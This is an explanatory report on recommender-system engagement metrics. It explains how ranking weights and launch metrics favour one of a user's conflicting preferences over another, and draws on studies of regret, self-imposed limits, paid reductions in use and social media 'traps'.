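# How designers choose which of a user's conflicting preferences an engagement metric rewards

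## What an engagement metric is and how one person's preferences can conflict

An engagement metric is a number that a service computes from its users' behavior, such as how often they click, how long they watch, how many replies they write, or how soon they come back. The service's staff use this number as a target. Social networks, video sites, music services and news apps use these metrics to decide which items each user sees first, and engineers call the software that selects the items a recommender system. The people who run these systems mostly rank items based on what users did with earlier ones, rather than asking users what they want from a feed.

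An engagement metric works well for a person who wants one thing, but one person's wants can conflict. Suppose someone opens a feed at ten in the evening, means to watch for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at midnight. She laughs at some clips, sends her sister a recipe and writes four replies in an argument about a bus lane. The service logs two hours of watch time, a share and four replies, which is a good result on any engagement metric. The feed gives her the next clip she wants a few hundred times, but it does not serve her wish to be asleep by half past ten. The argument is harder to classify, because she wants to win it but would also like to be someone who scrolls past.

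### How a recommender ranks a feed

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual design of a platform recommender, based on company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The steps are nearly the same across services, though the details vary.

After automatic filters remove posts that break the rules, a search that takes little compute narrows what may be millions of items to a few hundred candidates that the user might care about. X, formerly Twitter, gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which is based on the ranking code the company released in 2025.

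Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to respond to each candidate post in ways such as clicking, liking, replying or sharing. The models learn from signals, which are recorded acts or answers of a user, such as a click, a second watched, a reply, a tap on "not interested" or a survey response. Nearly all signals are acts, because acts are so plentiful. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calculates in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. He also explains that companies care about revenue or contented users but aim at engagement because they can't tell from those larger goals which post to show a person now, whereas every post shown produces some evidence of engagement or the lack of it.

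The system then combines the predictions into a ranking score, the number by which it orders items for the user. Usually this is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + w₃ · P(share) + …

Here P(like) is the predicted probability of a like, and each w is a weight, a multiplier that sets how much one predicted signal counts. Weights can be negative. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions and gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting an author, so a post likely to provoke these actions ranks lower. Finally, the system sorts the candidates by score and adjusts the order slightly, for instance to keep one author from filling the screen.

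People make choices at every step of this sequence, beginning with what to predict. If nobody builds a model to predict whether the late scroller will be glad tomorrow to have watched a clip, the score can't account for it, whatever the weights. Most companies include some terms besides engagement. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article about feeds and authenticity, reproduces a simplified formula from Thorburn and colleagues. In that formula, a share counts ten times as much as a like, and near-certain clickbait lowers a post's score by as much as a near-certain share would raise it.

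Somebody then has to set the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X's published weights from 2023 were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and that the company cut the reply weight to 5.0 in August 2026. The following invented model forecasts for our user, per thousand showings of each sort of post, illustrate what such a cut can do if the other two weights stay the same.

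| Post | Likes | Reposts | Replies | Score at reply weight 13.5 | Score at reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus-lane argument | 5 | 1 | 3 | 44 | 18.5 |
| Friend's holiday photos | 30 | 3 | 1 | 31.5 | 23 |

Changing from the old weight to the new one moves the photos above the argument, with the order switching at 7.25. The user and the forecasts about her stay the same. Li and Gao likewise treat estimating how a user will react as forecasting, and setting what each reaction is worth as the platform's judgement.

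When companies stop setting weights by hand, people still judge what to reward, but that judgement is harder to see. Thorburn and colleagues name Google and LinkedIn as firms that have let an algorithm choose the weights to maximise a single overriding metric, such as retention (whether users keep coming back), but somebody still chose the metric. Other companies train a neural network to produce the score directly. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Feeds* that the network learns from examples that engineers have already labelled, using rules that assign a value to each kind of past act.

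Outsiders already have trouble seeing the formula a platform uses to rank posts. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, the formula was missing. Narayanan notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that staff changed the weights so often that they stored them apart from the code, and the company had to publish them separately. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer could often tell what a piece of ranking code did but not how much effect it had, because the release didn't include the values it ran with.

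Designers also choose which metric decides whether a ranking change goes live, a choice outsiders tend to overlook. A team usually tests a change with an A/B test, which shows the new version to a random group of users and compares them with a control group on the chosen metric. Narayanan recounts that by early 2021 Facebook had surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained models on the answers, and used them to rank the bad posts lower. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people also opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version. An engagement metric used at the launch stage had limited how much the survey answers could affect the ranking. Someone who sees only a ranking's weights therefore misses perhaps half of the decision. Incentives inside companies also favor engagement, since according to Moehring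 and colleagues they reward product teams for short-term gains in usage.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

"What the user wants" can mean at least three things, and the late scroller's evening comes out differently under each.

Her revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants, based on what she chose or did. By that measure, she wanted two hours of clips and a fight about a bus lane. This inference is uncertain even for a single act. Brown lists several possible explanations for why someone watched a video for twelve seconds. The viewer may enjoy such videos and want more, the video may have caught their eye even though they think the whole genre is a waste of time, they may have been hate-watching, or their spouse may have started talking.

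Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked. At ten o'clock she would have said ten minutes. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, treat such statements as a proxy for what people would choose after careful consideration. They are only a proxy because a person can answer a pop-up survey with as little thought as she gives to tapping a heart, or give the answer that sounds respectable.

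Reflective preference is what a person wants on consideration, including which of her own impulses she wants to win. Suppose that at breakfast she thinks back over the evening. She is glad of the first half hour and the exchange with her sister, but she would cut the rest, and she wishes the argument had never come up. That matches neither the two hours she spent nor the ten minutes she announced. Moehring and colleagues similarly define "long-term user value" by people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences and aspirations. To learn what users want on reflection, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) suggests showing them a summary of a month's recommendations and usage, giving them time to think, and then asking how well it all fits their goals. Philosophers dispute whether reflection should override impulse. But what a person does, what she says she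 wants, and what she wants on reflection can differ, and clicks and watch time bear most directly on what she does.

### Three ways for a person to be divided

In this report, two of a person's preferences conflict when the same feed cannot satisfy both at once. Conflicts that arise in different ways need different remedies.

The most familiar conflict is between what a person wants now and what they want later, and the standard example is whether to keep scrolling or stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares it to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl almost without noticing, and the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would move the bowl away. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such a person as two selves. System 1 is impulsive and takes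 the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether a visit is worth making at all, and whether to stay once system 1 loses interest. The two selves disagree about quantity, so someone scrolling late at night may object to watching two hundred clips without objecting to any particular one. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that the same guest might be happy for the host to refill the salad, so a long session does not prove that there was a conflict.

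A conflict over outrage and calm can also be between two levels of desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are for things, from second-order desires, which are about which desires to have or act on. Brown applies this distinction to feeds with the example of headlines that promise "total outrage". A reader may reliably fall for them and still prefer not to. A time limit would not resolve this conflict. If the late scroller had stopped after exactly ten minutes, as she planned, but spent all ten on the bus lane, she would still have regretted what moved her. For political posts, there is some evidence of a gap between what people engage with and what they prefer. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked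 for them. This finding shows a difference between revealed and stated preferences, but it does not show that those users wished they were drawn to something else. Testing that stronger claim would require asking them a different question.

The third conflict is between roles or moods, as when the same person uses one video site to relax in the evening and to learn statistics on Saturday morning. She may fully endorse both wants, so asking which is her "real" preference doesn't help. But the site ranks videos using a single history of her clicks, so her evening viewing affects what it recommends on Saturday morning. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who puts on a music service while working and wants calm music. The platform gains from longer listening, and how long autoplay runs depends on the listener's impulsive self, so the music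 that prolongs the session may not suit the work. This example combines a conflict of roles with one between impulse and plan, as real cases often will. Distinguishing the two is still useful because a pure conflict of roles can sometimes be resolved by finding out what the person came for this time, without choosing one want over the other.

### The defence that users want it

Companies that rank by engagement can offer the "users want it" defence, which says that optimising engagement involves no value judgement because it only gives users what they want. The strongest version runs roughly as follows. Nobody forces a user to keep scrolling late at night. Finishing a clip takes time she could have spent on something else, while answering a survey takes almost no effort, so her behaviour is better evidence of what she wants than her answers. The models learn from her own history rather than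 an editor's judgement, and they can also count her blocks and "not interested" taps. If she wants calm posts at night, she will engage with them and the ranking will adjust. Narayanan imagines that a Facebook engineer might object to favouring career posts during working hours because people may secretly want to goof off at work, and it isn't the company's place to decide otherwise. If the feed really does make her life worse, she can delete the app, and the company will see the loss in its retention figures. Even critics concede part of this case. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions do mean happier users as long as system 1 plays no role. Anyone who overrides her clicks for the sake of her better self also has to decide what that self wants, quite possibly based on their own tastes. Stray and colleagues, who want recommenders to serve more than engagement, warn that the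 way companies now correct their systems privileges the designers' own moral views.

If the defence is right, the choice between watch time and replies is technical, and a good enough forecasting test could settle it. Otherwise, whoever picks the metric favours one of a user's wants over another. We therefore need to find out whether picking the metric is a value judgement, and how someone who has to pick one, or check somebody else's pick, can do it well. They can't decline to choose, because a recommender has to optimise something. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that anyone who says it should not optimise engagement should say what it should optimise instead.

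## How to find out whether a user's preferences conflict

Before choosing which of a user's preferences a metric should reward, a designer has to find out whether they conflict. Many people scroll for two hours and are glad they did, and their usage logs can look the same as those of people who regret it. Researchers have five main ways to tell these groups apart. They ask people about regret and ideal use, let them build a feed, offer them limits on their own later use, pay them to use less for a while, and ask what they would pay for everyone to leave the platform at the same time. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence, because people give up nothing when they answer a survey, but someone who gives up money or access has a reason to choose what they really want.

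### Asking about regret and ideal use

The cheapest method is to ask people whether they use a service too much. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song asked 1,933 American adults about their smartphone use at the start of a three-month experiment. So that no answer seemed expected, they told participants that some people feel they use their phones too much, while others are happy with their use or would like to use them more. About 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount and 0.5 percent said too little. The rest said too much, and on average they wanted to cut their use by 34 percent.

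People may state preferences that sound good, such as wanting to use their phones less. On average, though, these participants wanted 22 percent less Facebook, the same amount of email, news and maps, and slightly more music and podcasts. Those answers are more specific than a general wish to seem disciplined, but wanting less Facebook was probably also the respectable answer in 2020.

Asking people about individual sessions can show which ones they regret, which a question about overall use can't. In *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), 21 people, mostly undergraduates, spent a week answering a short survey after using social media apps. They rated their regret from 1 to 7 and compared the time they had spent with the time they had intended to spend. Over 1,445 sessions, overshooting the intended time predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length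 did (regression coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both into one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18, while the one for overshooting barely changed. Screen time is therefore a poor measure of conflict, since a person may regret an unplanned ten minutes more than a planned hour. Part of the link between overshooting and regret may exist because people who are annoyed about a session exaggerate how far it ran over.

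About 20 percent of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people and the rest from differences between one person's sessions, so a company that asks each user only once will miss most of the variation. Users regretted sessions between midnight and ten in the morning more than daytime sessions, even after Ahmed and colleagues allowed for session length.

Regret may also be brief. The researchers discarded answers given more than an hour after a session. Within that hour, people who answered later reported about as much regret as people who answered at once, but these ratings can't show whether anyone still regretted the session a week later. A designer who wants to learn users' reflective preferences should ask again after some time.

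Regret can also help locate a conflict within an app. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected a screenshot every five seconds from the phones of 17 Android users for a week, and had an AI model classify what each person was doing. Participants were most likely to regret viewing comments and posts that an algorithm had recommended. They often opened an app to message someone and drifted into browsing, which slightly increased their regret. These results suggest that the late scroller's preferences are more likely to conflict over the bus-lane argument and the recommended clips than over the recipe she sent her sister. These two studies had only 17 and 21 participants, though, so they are more useful for deciding where to look for conflicts than for estimating how many users have one.

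### Letting people build a feed

Asking users to build an ideal feed can show what they would rather have seen, which their regret about an evening's scrolling doesn't. Kim and colleagues tried this with young American adults. They first gave participants one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and recorded what they engaged with. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they didn't engage more with the high-quality sources.

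Twenty participants were then interviewed for an hour each. Each chose one of three imaginary users, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist, and picked and ranked posts for that person from a set of 15. The researchers compared the results with an engagement-maximising feed, which ranked posts by their total engagement on Facebook.

To compare two feeds, they used a measure called rank-biased overlap. It involves going down both lists together and calculating, at each depth, what share of the posts so far appears in both. The score is a weighted average of these shares:

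overlap = (1 − p) · (A₁ + p · A₂ + p² · A₃ + …)

Here A₃, for example, is the share of posts that the two lists' top threes have in common, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight falls further down the list. Identical rankings score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. If one feed shows posts A, B, C, D and another shows C, D, A, B, the shares for the top one, two, three and four posts are 0, 0, two thirds and 1. The score is low even though both feeds contain the same posts. The measure suits feeds because people see the top far more often than the bottom.

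Any two selections from the same 15 posts will overlap a little by chance, so Kim and colleagues also generated random feeds. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement-maximising feed significantly less than the random ones did. Participants therefore tended to push down or leave out the posts that draw engagement. If they had been indifferent to what draws engagement, their feeds would have overlapped with the engagement-maximising feed about as much as the random ones did.

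This result is weaker evidence than it may seem that one person's preferences conflict. The researchers wanted to learn how people explain the gap between what they want and what they engage with, so they screened out four people who showed no gap, and we can't use the study to estimate how common the gap is. Participants also built feeds for a young activist rather than for themselves. This relieved them of the pressure to look good, but what they thought the activist should read may differ from what they wanted to read. The engagement-maximising feed was based on what a crowd had clicked on, not on what each participant would have clicked on. It leaned to the political right while the participants' feeds leaned left, so some of the distance between the feeds may be because the participants disagreed with the crowd.

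Four of the 20 participants built feeds much like the engagement-maximising one. Two did so deliberately, and one reasoned that a company wants people to stay as long as possible. The other two wanted educational, trustworthy feeds but couldn't tell which outlets were reliable, so their feeds didn't reflect what they valued. Audits that ask people to rate posts from their own live feeds don't rely on an imaginary user or on other people's clicks.

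### Offering limits on later use

A user who locks herself out of Instagram for the night gives something up, which she doesn't have to do when she designs a virtuous feed. Economists call a tool like this lock a commitment device. A person who expects to stop when she means to has no use for one, so a user who sets a lock and keeps it probably expects to want something later that she doesn't want herself to have.

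In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tested an app that let people limit their own phone use. They recruited participants with Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention the research topic. All participants installed the app, which recorded their screen time, and a random 60 percent could also use it to set daily limits for each app on their phones. Any change to a limit took effect the next day. The researchers tracked six especially tempting apps: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They call time on all six "social media use", though it includes ordinary browsing.

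Although setting limits was optional and unpaid, about 89 percent of the people who could set them chose limits tight enough to have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, they used social media 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, less than the control group. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, and about 58 percent would have given up at least some money.

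Most participants could later "snooze" the limits they had set, in many cases after a wait of up to 20 minutes, and many did. If people had obeyed the limits, their earlier use of all apps would have fallen by 53 minutes a day. About half of the time participants saved on the six apps went to other apps on the phone.

People may have set limits to please the researchers, though that would explain a burst of enthusiasm in the first week better than limits that lasted for months. The people who set tighter limits had also reported more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. A more serious problem is that the surveys helped participants choose limits to match their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect the limits would have had less effect without this help.

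For the same reason, the fact that few users turn on a timer in the settings menu doesn't show that they are content. Only 5 percent of the people who took the first survey already used an app to limit their phone use. Some people also underestimate their future use. The control group's predictions were about six minutes a day too low, even though the researchers had just reminded participants of their recent use and offered rewards for accurate predictions.

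Smaller obstacles can be informative too. Ahmed and colleagues describe a field experiment with 280 people using One Sec, an app that makes users wait briefly before other apps open and lets them change their minds. Over six weeks, participants opened those apps 57 percent less often. If a wait of a few seconds stops someone from opening an app, she probably didn't want to open it very much, but this alone doesn't show that she wanted something else more.

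Time limits don't suit everyone whose wants conflict. Someone who uses a video site both to learn statistics and to relax may want different videos at different times, rather than fewer videos. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2023) describes a YouTube app that lets such people switch between a mode that hides recommendations and one that shows them. In a three-week experiment, 46 people used three versions of the app for a week each, and the switchable version improved both their short-term satisfaction and how well their use fitted their long-term goals. The switch restricts people less than a lock does, so using it is weaker evidence that they struggle with self-control, but it gives the designer a direct record of what they came for.

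### Paying people to use less

A person can use an app heavily out of habit without having conflicting preferences. Allcott and colleagues define habit formation as use today that increases demand tomorrow. This can be harmless, as when someone gets more out of a service after learning how to use it. They define a self-control problem as using more in the moment than one would have chosen in advance, which is a conflict between preferences. They included payments in their experiment to measure the two separately.

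In one experiment, a random quarter of the participants could earn $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily social media use over three weeks, up to $150. This was about $2.50 for each hour they gave up. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39 percent. A contented user would also take the money if an hour of scrolling was worth less than $2.50 to her, so this drop alone isn't evidence of conflict. The useful evidence is that the same people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The researchers attribute this lasting difference to a weaker habit.

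To combine this with the results from the limits, they built a model of how much a person uses the apps. In words, its simplest version is

use = (liking + habit + temptation − price) ÷ slope

where the slope is how quickly the value of another hour falls as use rises. Each part of the experiment pins down a different term:

- The payment works like a price of $2.50 an hour. Since it cut use by 56 minutes, the slope is about 2.68.
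- The limit leaves price and liking alone and, by assumption, removes temptation. It cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks, so temptation is worth 2.68 × 24.3/60, or about $1.09 an hour.
- The 19 and 12 minutes that remained after the payments ended show how strong the habit is and how fast it fades.

Habit makes the effect of temptation larger, because giving in today increases demand tomorrow. Based on the researchers' estimates, each minute of lasting reduction leads to about another half minute through weaker habit. Without temptation, use would therefore fall by 24 + 12 + 6 + … minutes, or about 48 minutes a day in the long run. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day at the start, so Allcott and colleagues attribute 31 percent of social media use to self-control problems.

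The 16 percent drop was measured directly, while the 31 percent figure is an estimate that depends on the model. The researchers call their estimate conservative because most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a higher figure. However, the model predicts that the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habit responds differently to limits than to payments.

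Averages also hide users who have little or no conflict. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief that revisits the experiment, estimates that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Cutting everyone's use by 48 minutes a day would override the preferences of many people who already use the apps about as much as they want to. The survey questions help to identify people who use them more than they want to. Both the payments and the limits improved self-reported phone use and well-being two to three times as much among participants who had shown more interest in cutting down at the start.

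A conflict can be common and still do each person fairly little harm. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and note that people can overuse something and still benefit from it overall. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. The limits had no clear effect on well-being at all. These figures may be out of date, since the experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos spread across most platforms. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the estimated share of use due to self-control problems rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble American adults.

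### Asking what people would pay for everyone to leave

All of these methods leave other people's behaviour unchanged. But someone may use an app, with no lapse of self-control, only because everyone around her does. She wants to be on the app as long as her friends are there and also wants the app not to exist, and reordering her feed can't satisfy both preferences.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, designed an experiment to detect this conflict among American college students. They first asked TikTok or Instagram users whether they would deactivate their account for four weeks in return for a given sum. They then raised or lowered the offer depending on the answer, until they had narrowed the student's price to a $20 range. To encourage honest answers, they explained that a computer would generate an offer for a randomly selected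 student, who would receive it only if her earlier answers showed that she would accept it. A student who exaggerated her price could therefore miss a deal she wanted.

The researchers then asked each student for the same price, but supposing they had also offered every other participating student at the university money to deactivate. Finally, they asked each student to imagine deciding for the whole group. She could leave things as they were or have all participating students deactivate, herself included, with the researchers compensating the others. She first made this choice with no money for herself, and then with sums of up to $200, so the researchers could find out how much she would pay or need to be paid for everyone to deactivate. The researchers said they would carry out one of the two group plans if they could recruit more than two thirds of the students at a university.

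Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages for people who used the platforms:

| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student, after everyone else has received an offer | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| All participating students | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

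The first and last rows differ because the first compares using the app with being off it while everyone else is on it, and the last compares using it with nobody being on it. If the first comparison favours the app and the last goes against it, the student is in what the researchers call a product market trap. This can happen only if being left out is worse for her than the app not existing. In the last comparison, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 40 percent on TikTok and 76 percent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

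A standard measure of what users want would include only the first row, which suggests that they value the apps highly. That row leaves out people who don't use the apps, yet 83 percent of TikTok non-users and 56 percent of Instagram non-users in the experiment would pay something for the group to deactivate.

When the researchers ran the same procedure for map apps, people valued their existence and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them, so the students weren't simply objecting to any app they were asked about. Some students may still dislike TikTok in particular, or disapprove of how much time others spend on it. In the 2023 version of the study, only 57 percent of active TikTok users and 46 percent of active Instagram users agreed to take part, and many of those who refused said they didn't want to be off the platform while their friends were on it. The sample may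 therefore be missing the most attached users, although 39 percent of the people who turned down the Instagram study also said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Students put the chance that the group deactivation of Instagram would happen at about 45 percent, but their doubt probably doesn't explain the result, because those who thought the deactivation more likely valued the platform even less.

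The share of users found to be in a trap also depends on how researchers ask. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly, with no money involved, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, compared with the 60 percent who gave it a negative value in the paid choices. One possible reason is that a student might welcome a four-week break for her whole campus without wanting TikTok to disappear permanently. But that can't explain the Instagram results, where more users preferred a world without the platform when asked directly (57 percent) than gave it a negative value in the paid choices (46 percent).

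## How to tell which preference a metric rewards

A designer who has found a conflict between a user's preferences still has to work out which one the service's metric rewards. The metric's name is a poor guide. For example, Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" was a points total in which one long insult could earn as much as thirty likes. The designer can learn more by taking one signal at a time and asking why a user might have produced it, which of her preferences would not affect it, and which posts would rise if the service ranked by that signal alone.

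### What each signal records

A click records a user's interest in a headline or thumbnail before they have seen the content behind it. The click counts the same whether or not the content matches what they promised, so ranking by clicks favours items that promise a lot. Ranking by clicks can even reward failed searches. *On YouTube's recommendation system* describes a tennis fan who wants to see a Wimbledon match but clicks on one video after another of people in their bedrooms talking about it. Each wrong video adds a click, and the fan stops clicking after finding the match.

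A missing click is hard to interpret too. In an interview covered by PPC Land (2026), Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described a viewer who seemed to be missing a creator's new videos. Staff checked the logs and found that YouTube had recommended the videos 19 times and the viewer hadn't noticed.

Watch time records how long something held a person's attention, and a long session may be one she enjoyed or one she regrets. Beaupré mentions viewers who stay with a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. Narayanan, in his Knight First Amendment Institute article on Twitter's code, warned that ranking by how long people pause on a post would amplify trashy content that they can't help staring at, even if they would never share it. A watch-time target also works against posts that send people to other sites. In October 2023 X's owner, Elon Musk, advised users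 to post long pieces on the site itself, because its algorithm tries to optimise time spent and so links get less attention, according to Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (2023). If a user would rather read the linked article, leaving to read it reduces her recorded time on the site.

A reply shows that a person had something to say, whether to thank the author, correct a mistake or win a fight. CBS News, reporting on Facebook's internal documents, noted that users who commented to show their dissatisfaction didn't know that the algorithm would treat the comment as meaningful engagement and show them more of the same. Ranking by replies favours posts that start arguments, and probably also posts with an error that many readers can correct. It works against useful posts that leave nothing to add, such as a friend's guide to mending a tap. Some services try to separate conversations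 from outbursts. Social Media Today reported that X's earlier published weights gave 13.5 to a reply but 75 to a reply that the post's author then engaged with. This rewards people who shout and leave less, but it still rewards quarrels, because people in a quarrel also answer each other.

A reaction takes a single tap, and the same reaction can mean opposite things. One person taps the angry face under a post about a cruel landlord to side with the person who posted it, and another taps it to see fewer posts like it. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, although using it made Facebook show them similar posts more often. Meanings also vary by country. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz) reports that a Facebook employee wrote in 2019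 that people in Myanmar take a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. Posts that provoke a quick feeling get many reactions, while useful but dull posts may get none.

A share shows that a person wants someone else to see an item, but not whether she enjoyed it herself. She may be sharing it to help a friend, show off or invite people to laugh at the author. Public resharing also carries posts to people who never chose to follow the author. Facebook researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", as Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. When Facebook surveyed its users, many put a low value on having their own posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

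Return visits come closest to reflecting what the forward-looking self wants, because a user opens the app before any particular post has caught her attention. But she may also open it out of habit, or because she would feel left out if she didn't, as many students in a study by Bursztyn and colleagues said they would. A return visit also doesn't show which post brought her back, so companies use return visits more to judge changes to the whole system than to rank single posts.

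A change that increases visits can make a service worse in other ways. In a 2018 internal presentation, which Gizmodo (2022) published, a Facebook employee wrote that usage and engagement drop immediately wherever the company turns ranking off. The employee concluded that ranking was "probably" good, but that it also led people to share less that is personal, because hiding dull posts from distant acquaintances lets them add "friends" almost without limit. Other employees disagreed in the comments. Conversations between friends also aren't necessarily the best way to bring people back. Metz reports that by early 2019 Facebook's ranking team had concluded that rewarding interactions between users no longer increased the number of sessions, and that ranking public content was a better way to increase it.

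### Four posts and four winners

Suppose a service's models make these forecasts for four posts the late scroller might see tonight. The last column is the predicted share of viewers who will later say the post was worth their time.

| Post | Click rate | Seconds watched | Reply rate | Later call it worth their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 0.30 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Gossip headline | 0.50 | 15 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
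| Autoplay compilation | 0.20 | 90 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Friend's repair guide | 0.15 | 60 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The gossip headline comes first if the service ranks by clicks, the compilation if it ranks by seconds and the quarrel if it ranks by replies. The repair guide comes first only in the last column, which the service can't fill in from behaviour during the session.

Most services combine several signals, so suppose this one uses

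score = clicks + 0.01 × seconds + w × replies

and has yet to choose w, the weight on replies. The quarrel's score is then 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.08w, and the others follow in the same way.

| Post | Score | At w = 1 | At w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 0.70 + 0.08w | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| Gossip headline | 0.65 + 0.01w | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Autoplay compilation | 1.10 + 0.005w | 1.105 | 1.15 |
| Friend's repair guide | 0.75 + 0.02w | 0.77 | 0.95 |

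The compilation scores higher at w = 1, and the quarrel scores higher at w = 10. Their scores are equal when 0.70 + 0.08w = 1.10 + 0.005w, or at about w = 5.3. The metric favours her wish to keep watching below that value and her wish to join the fight above it. At w = 10, replies supply 0.80 of the quarrel's 1.50 points, even though her predicted chance of replying is only 8 percent.

A reply weight of 10 is high or low only relative to the other weights. If the service doubled the weight on seconds to 0.02, the tie would move to w = 12, and the compilation would lead at w = 10 as well.

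The repair guide never ranks first, whatever the value of w, and no other set of positive weights on clicks, seconds and replies can put it there. A blend of 60 percent compilation and 40 percent quarrel would have a click rate of 0.24, a watch time of 70 seconds and a reply rate of 0.035. Each of these is higher than the guide's, so the blend outscores the guide under any such weights. Since the blend's score is a weighted average of the compilation's and the quarrel's, at least one of those two must also outscore the guide. Tuning the three weights can only change which of the compilation, the quarrel and the gossip ranks first. To put the guide first, a team would need another signal, such as an answer to a survey.

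To run the same check on real posts, a designer can sort a sample by each predicted signal alone and read the top of every list, then change one weight at a time and note where the top-ranked post changes. If a kind of post that users praise in surveys never reaches the top under any weights, the problem is the choice of signals.

### YouTube's move from views to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggested videos favoured whatever would get the most views, which rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. YouTube then switched to watch time. It told creators in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* that it would suggest videos that increased the total time a viewer spent on the site, including on the videos she watched afterwards.

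The post said that when viewers watched more, it signalled to YouTube that they were happier with what they had found. It added that more viewing would mean more revenue for creators, and that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, which left YouTube "a lot of growing to do". The link between viewing and happiness was an assumption that held better for some viewers than for others. The tennis fan gains from the change because footage of the match now ranks above a video with a misleading thumbnail. For someone who means to be asleep by half past ten, a system that aims for longer sessions favours the wish to see the next video over the wish to sleep.

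Views fell by 20 percent immediately, according to YouTube's later post. The company told creators that total viewing time rose at once and kept rising, but Softpedia reported that time on the site fell along with views, even though the average viewing of a video grew from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That increase of about 17 percent, combined with 20 percent fewer views, would leave total viewing about 7 percent lower. This fits Softpedia's account better, but the two figures may cover different periods. In both accounts, people clicked less and stayed longer with each video, but neither account includes a measure of whether they were happier.

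Pew Research Center (2018) simulated 174,117 journeys through YouTube's recommendations. Each started from a random video on a popular English-language channel and followed four recommendations in a row. The recommended videos got progressively longer and more popular. A watch-time target would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

YouTube came to doubt its assumption, conceding in a later post that "not all watchtime is equal". The post's author admits to having stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving at cooking. The company therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Since few people answer, a model trained on the answers predicts ratings for everyone else. Staff keep some answers out of the training data to check its predictions.

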